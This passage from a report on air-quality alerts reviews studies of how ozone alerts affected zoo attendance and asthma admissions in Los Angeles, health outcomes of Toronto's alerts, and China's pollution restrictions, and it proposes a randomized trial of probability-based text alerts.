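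Hospital records also suggest that families protected their children on the worst days. For children aged 5 to 19, an extra 0.01 parts per million of ozone over five days raised asthma admissions by an estimated 1.1% when the analysis ignored alerts and forecasts, and by 2.9% when it accounted for them. The alerts made no difference to admissions among adults under 65. These results are less reliable than the attendance results because they rely on statistical controls for weather and season rather than on a comparison at the alert trigger.

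People responded to the alerts even though they were poor forecasts. Of 104 alerts in the zoo's area, fewer than 20% were correct, and ozone passed the trigger on 35 days with no alert. Neidell found no significant difference between the response to correct and mistaken alerts. This is some evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, although visitors can't easily tell afterwards whether an ozone alert was right. The similar response also means that most of the cancelled visits fell on days when ozone stayed below the trigger, so better forecasts could have shifted those cancellations to days when they did more good.

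A pollution index appeared in the newspaper every day, but Graff Zivin and Neidell conclude from the attendance data that people responded to the alerts and not to the underlying index. Radio and television carried the alerts, so publicity may explain the difference. Either way, a probability on a web page is unlikely to have the effect of a broadcast warning.

### A second day of smog

In Los Angeles, an alert was followed by another the next day 41% of the time. *Days of Haze* (Graff Zivin and Neidell, 2008) used the same attendance data to test whether people kept responding when alerts were issued on consecutive days. On the first day, attendance fell by 15% at the zoo and 8% at the observatory. On the second, it fell by 5% at the zoo and did not fall at the observatory, and neither result was statistically significant. After a day without an alert, the response at the zoo returned in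 full, and attendance fell by 18% at the next alert.

Graff Zivin and Neidell attribute the weaker response on the second consecutive day of alerts to the growing difficulty of staying in, since a family can postpone a zoo trip by one day more easily than by three. Zoo members, who live nearby and can rearrange their plans, responded as much on the second day as on the first.

When the researchers separated the second and third days of a spell of alerts, the response at the zoo was 13% on the first day, 12% on the second and zero on the third. Third days made up only about 1% of the record, or some 19 days, so the evidence for fatigue within a spell is stronger than the evidence for the day it begins.

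If people will stay in for only a day or two, the choice of day matters. Graff Zivin and Neidell suggest issuing a single alert for the worse of two days. An agency would then need a forecast of how the two days compare, which separate probabilities for each day don't provide. It would also need another way to reach the most vulnerable, because older people and families with infants kept responding on the third day and would have used an alert that the agency held back.

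### Toronto's alerts and hospital visits

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) made the same kind of comparison for health in *Effect of air quality alerts on human health*. They followed all 2.6 million residents of Toronto from 2003 to 2012 and measured seven outcomes: deaths from cardiovascular disease, deaths from respiratory disease, and hospital admissions or emergency visits for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

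Toronto followed its alert trigger less strictly than California did. Public Health Ontario's *Air pollution alerts without enforceable actions may be inadequate* (2018) reports that air pollution exceeded the trigger level on 41 days, while the authorities issued alerts on 62. Some alerts proved unnecessary, and some days with poor air quality had no alert. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of a day qualifying for an alert separately from the effect of the alert itself.

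Alerts reduced emergency visits for asthma by 25% (95% confidence interval 1% to 47%), or 4.73 visits per million people per day (0.55 to 9.38). None of the other six outcomes changed significantly, although asthma and COPD admissions tended to fall.

The asthma result could be due to chance, as Public Health Ontario acknowledges. With seven independent outcomes and no real effects, the probability that at least one would look significant is about 30%. The two estimates of the reduction are also hard to reconcile. Toronto averaged at most 27 events a day for any one outcome, or about 10 per million people, so 4.73 fewer per million would be a drop of nearly half rather than a quarter, unless asthma visits were far more common on days near the trigger.

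Chen and colleagues did not observe whether anyone changed plans. People with heart disease may already spend most of their time indoors, in which case an alert would change little about their behavior. The study also counts only illness severe enough for hospital care, so it would miss any reduction in milder illness.

### Alerts that trigger restrictions

Alerts have larger effects where they trigger restrictions as well as advice. Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*, studied 57 cities in northern China from 2018 to 2022, where a forecast of bad air triggers factory cuts, construction bans and traffic limits. They trained a machine-learning model on days without alerts and used it to estimate how polluted the alert days would otherwise have been. Measured PM2.5 was about 44 µg/m³, or 38%, lower than the estimate,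 and they calculate that this reduction prevented about 54,000 deaths.

The estimate depends on a model trained mainly on cleaner days but used to predict the dirtiest ones. Dai and colleagues corrected for this with factors based on past winters. If the correction was too large, the estimate would overstate how much pollution the alerts prevented. Evidence from other cities is mixed. Dai and colleagues cite a study that found no significant fall in particles from Delhi's scheme to keep half of the cars off the road on alternate days, and another in which air-quality alerts cut cycling in Sydney by 14–35%.

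The Chinese figures measure the effect of restrictions, while the Los Angeles and Toronto figures measure the effect of advice. A forecast that triggers restrictions protects even people who never hear of it, so its errors also do more harm, both to health and through lost wages.

### How response limits the value of a forecast

When an alert is only advisory, a better forecast helps only the people who act on it. Suppose that, for the Bangladesh warnings described earlier, a precaution costs €20 and avoids €100 of harm on an unhealthy day. Over 1,000 days, a person who would otherwise do nothing would save about €24,100 by following the point forecast's warnings and about €26,000 by following the probability model's.

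If only 15% of residents follow the warnings, roughly the response at the zoo, the average saving per resident is about €3,600 with the point forecast and €3,900 with the probability model. Raising the response to just over 16% with the point forecast would save as much as switching to the probability model. This comparison would differ for other costs and cities, and a better forecast may be worth far more where it replaces one as poor as the Los Angeles alerts.

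The calculation also assumes that people respond equally to both kinds of warning. The salting game suggests they don't, since probabilities raised trust but also discouraged action at low risks. It is unknown which effect would be stronger in an air-quality service.

### An experiment that would settle it

Comparisons around an alert trigger can't fill this gap because they measure only the effect of an alert against no alert. If a service switched to a probability trigger, these comparisons would still measure that effect, just at a different threshold. A direct test has to send different alerts to similar people on the same day.

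The UK's new text-message service would suit such a trial. Its managers could assign subscribers at random to four groups:

| | Message gives the category only | Message adds the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alert when the point forecast reaches "high" | Group A | Group B |
| Alert when the chance of "high" passes a cut-off | Group C | Group D |

The managers would use data from earlier years to choose a cut-off that makes both rules trigger the same number of alerts. Otherwise, one rule could do better by triggering more alerts. Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the wording, and comparing A with C would measure the effect of choosing days by probability. Only days when the two rules disagree would contribute to the second comparison. The probabilities would need calibrating beforehand, or the trial would test misleading numbers.

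Hospital visits would be a poor main outcome in a trial of alerts. Reliably detecting a 10% reduction takes about 2,800 visits, but a million subscribers with Toronto's rates would make at most about 300 emergency visits for asthma over 30 alert days. Behaviour is easier to measure, since detecting a rise from 13% to 16% in the share of people who change their plans takes about 2,200 people per group. For subscribers who agree, researchers could also record time outdoors by phone and inhaler use with devices that log each dose.

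They would also need to ask what people gave up, such as runs and school trips. Without that information, a trial could show that one alert makes people more cautious, but not that it leads them to better decisions. The trial should run for at least two seasons, because the students in the salting experiment reacted differently depending on whether they saw good or bad forecasts first.
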